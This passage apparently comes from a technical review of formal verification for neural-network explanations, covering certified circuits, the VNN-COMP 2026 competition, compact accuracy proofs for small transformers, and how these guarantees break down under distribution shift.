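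When certifying an explanation, it helps to give the verifier the model and the explanation together so that it can bound the difference between them. For example, the earlier model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), and its explanation is g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, each function ranges from 0 to 2, so the ranges alone only show that the gap is at most 2. The difference f − g is 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), which is zero throughout this square, so a verifier that bounds the difference directly can prove that the gap is zero. On the square from 0 to 3, it would find the gap of 10 at (3, 0) without any data.

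The standard test of these tools is an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. The competition's problems include networks with up to 138 million parameters, but parameter counts can be misleading, since one set has networks with up to 68 million parameters in which only five inputs vary. In 2026 the organizers introduced a format that lets one query refer to several networks, which is necessary for comparing a model with an explanation. They also added a set of monotonicity problems that uses this format.

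Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round at every step. To settle disputes, the competition's organizers run each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a case very close to the limit can still depend on the details of the arithmetic. The tools can also contain bugs, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

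### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to find circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that has a shared input and returns both outputs. They then ask the verifier to prove that

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z,

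where f_C is the circuit, f_G is the full network and δ is a tolerance. The region Z consists of small balls around chosen images, in which each pixel value can change by up to ε. Most images in such a ball appear in no dataset, so the guarantee does reach beyond the data, though not far.

A circuit's output also depends on which values replace those of the components outside it. Researchers often use zeros or averages, which the network might never produce. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit processes an image x, while the components outside it take the values they would have for an altered image z in the ball around x. For every such z, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's output for x. To check this, they build a double network in which one half processes z and passes the outside components' values to the half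 that processes x.

They also want the circuit to be small, but "small" can mean several things. Their example is a network that combines six components with XOR, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
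|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the match | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(For the weakest kind, the paper's own example is v₁ to v₅, but that circuit is locally minimal too.)

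The main search goes through the components once and removes each one that the circuit can provably do without. A binary search needs far fewer queries but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. The main search gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match, which Hadad and colleagues prove holds under three conditions. The circuit must have both guarantees, the region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region of inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the larger region must be one that a single input there produces. Real networks will rarely meet the last condition, because later activations depend on earlier ones, and interchange interventions have the same problem.

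Under the same conditions, they can also calculate a lower limit on the size of any matching circuit. They look for groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the match. Every matching circuit must include at least one component from each group, so it must be at least as large as the smallest set that does. In the digit network, some circuits from the main search were exactly that size.

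The experiments covered networks that recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). One version of the search checked only three sample images at a time, while the other required a certificate at every step. The verifier then tested the sample-based circuits over the same balls:

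| Network | Components | ε | Sample-based: average size | Sample-based: share that passed | Certified: average size | Certified: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

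The certified circuits pass by construction, so the informative result is the others' failure rate. Even at 0.015, the largest ε in the table, an altered photograph looks almost identical to the original. The sample-based search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed even this close to the images used to find them. These figures exclude the 1–5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

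A classifier's circuit can pass the test and still choose a different class from the network, because the test checks only that the score of the correct class stays within a tolerance. The tolerance is 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. These scores are on a logarithmic scale, so a change of 2 multiplies the odds of a class by about 7, and a change of 5 by about 150. For the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that required the correct class to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sample-based circuits passed.

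The results for patching robustness were similar. Of the circuits found with zeros or averages, 33% to 63% passed, depending on the network. On the digits, the certified circuits were also smaller, with 17.0 neurons on average compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. On the photographs, they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network. The comparison excludes the 31% of photograph cases on which the verifier ran out of time.

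The size of the region is a bigger problem when the concern is distribution shift. At ε = 0.005, certified circuits for the digits needed 14.5 of the 34 neurons on average. At 0.05, they needed 28.8, and the search took 28 minutes. As the region grows, the circuit approaches the whole network and explains less. A new camera or an unfamiliar style of handwriting would change many pixels by far more than 0.05. The networks are also tiny. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

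### A circuit that survives changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee that works for larger models. It certifies that a search would still choose the same components if someone changed a few of the examples used to find the circuit, but it doesn't certify that the circuit matches the model on new inputs.

The method runs an ordinary circuit search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p. It keeps a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, rejects one that is absent from more than a share τ, and leaves the rest undecided. The final circuit contains only the components it keeps. The guarantee covers up to

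r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples.

Changing r examples affects a run only if at least one of them is not deleted, which happens with probability 1 − pʳ. A component's frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A frequency that starts above τ stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula.

This argument proves slightly less than the paper's theorem states. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one change to the dataset. After that change, a component that appeared in 96% of runs might appear in only 56%, which is still a majority but too few to keep it. Repeating the whole procedure on the changed dataset might therefore leave that component undecided.

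For image classifiers, the guarantee covers one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, it covers between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Reaching 59 requires p = 0.99, so each run uses only one prompt on average. On an image classifier, the method takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search, because the runs can share most of their work.

As with feature attributions, stability doesn't make a circuit faithful to the model. The paper also reports that certified circuits work better on unfamiliar images, but this is a measured result that the certificate doesn't guarantee. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool standard classifiers, certified circuits found on ordinary photographs were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for uncertified circuits. But the full network was right only 7% of the time. The circuit and the network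 can therefore have agreed on at most 13% of these images (7% where both were right and 6% where both made the same mistake), so the circuit explains the network very poorly here. The high score is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, and a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

### Proofs that use an explanation

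An explanation can also help prove a property of the model itself, such as its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This is impossible for larger models, so a proof has to take shortcuts, and a good explanation should show which ones are safe.

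The transformers had one attention head and no MLP. The head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. Gross and colleagues proved that such a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the number of cases to check from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

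Running the model on every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. The proof based on simpler sequences took about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31%. A proof that relied more heavily on the explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. Among the shortest proofs, the guarantee was tighter for models that the explanation described more closely, so the method also measures how good an explanation is.

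These guarantees assume that every sequence is equally likely. If a shift made some sequences ten times as common, the reweighting bound would allow up to 46.9% of the new inputs to fall outside the 95.31% guarantee.

Later work applied the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how an MLP adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' more complete explanation led to a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. The guarantee was weaker for the other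 55%, either because the explanation fits them less well or because the proof's bound is too loose.

The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors compound. When a proof replaces part of a network with an approximation, it has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows the problem clearly. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once, and the paper sets out how to turn one into a proof automatically. If εₗ is the error limit after layer l and Kₗ is that layer's Lipschitz constant, then

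εₗ = Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

With a constant of 2 at every layer, an error of 0.01 grows to more than 10 after ten layers, even if no layer adds new error. The paper's bounds were informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, even though its main test model had only 33 million parameters.

One response is to give up worst-case proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and works out approximately how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random sampling with the same amount of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was greater for rare outputs, which sampling often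 misses. But the estimate could be wrong for a particular network, and the main tests used networks with random weights, not trained ones. The method also requires a mathematical description of the input distribution, which is possible for a board game but not for next year's hospital patients.

### Right answers and future inputs

Gross and colleagues could prove that their models were accurate because their task, finding the largest of four numbers, has an exactly defined answer. No formula gives the right diagnosis for every possible patient, so a proof about a diagnostic model can show what the model will output or how closely an explanation will match that output, but not whether the output is correct.

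Someone also has to choose the region. For a network that classifies images, the set of all possible pixel values contains every future image, but almost everything in that set is noise, and a small circuit is unlikely to match the network on all of it. Choosing a smaller region requires guessing which images will arrive. A program can warn the user when a new input lies outside the region, but the guarantee doesn't cover that input.

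This check can't detect a change in what the inputs mean. If a new virus produces the same blood test results as a familiar one but needs a different treatment, every patient's results may fall inside the certified region. The explanation will still match the model, but both may be wrong about which drug to use.
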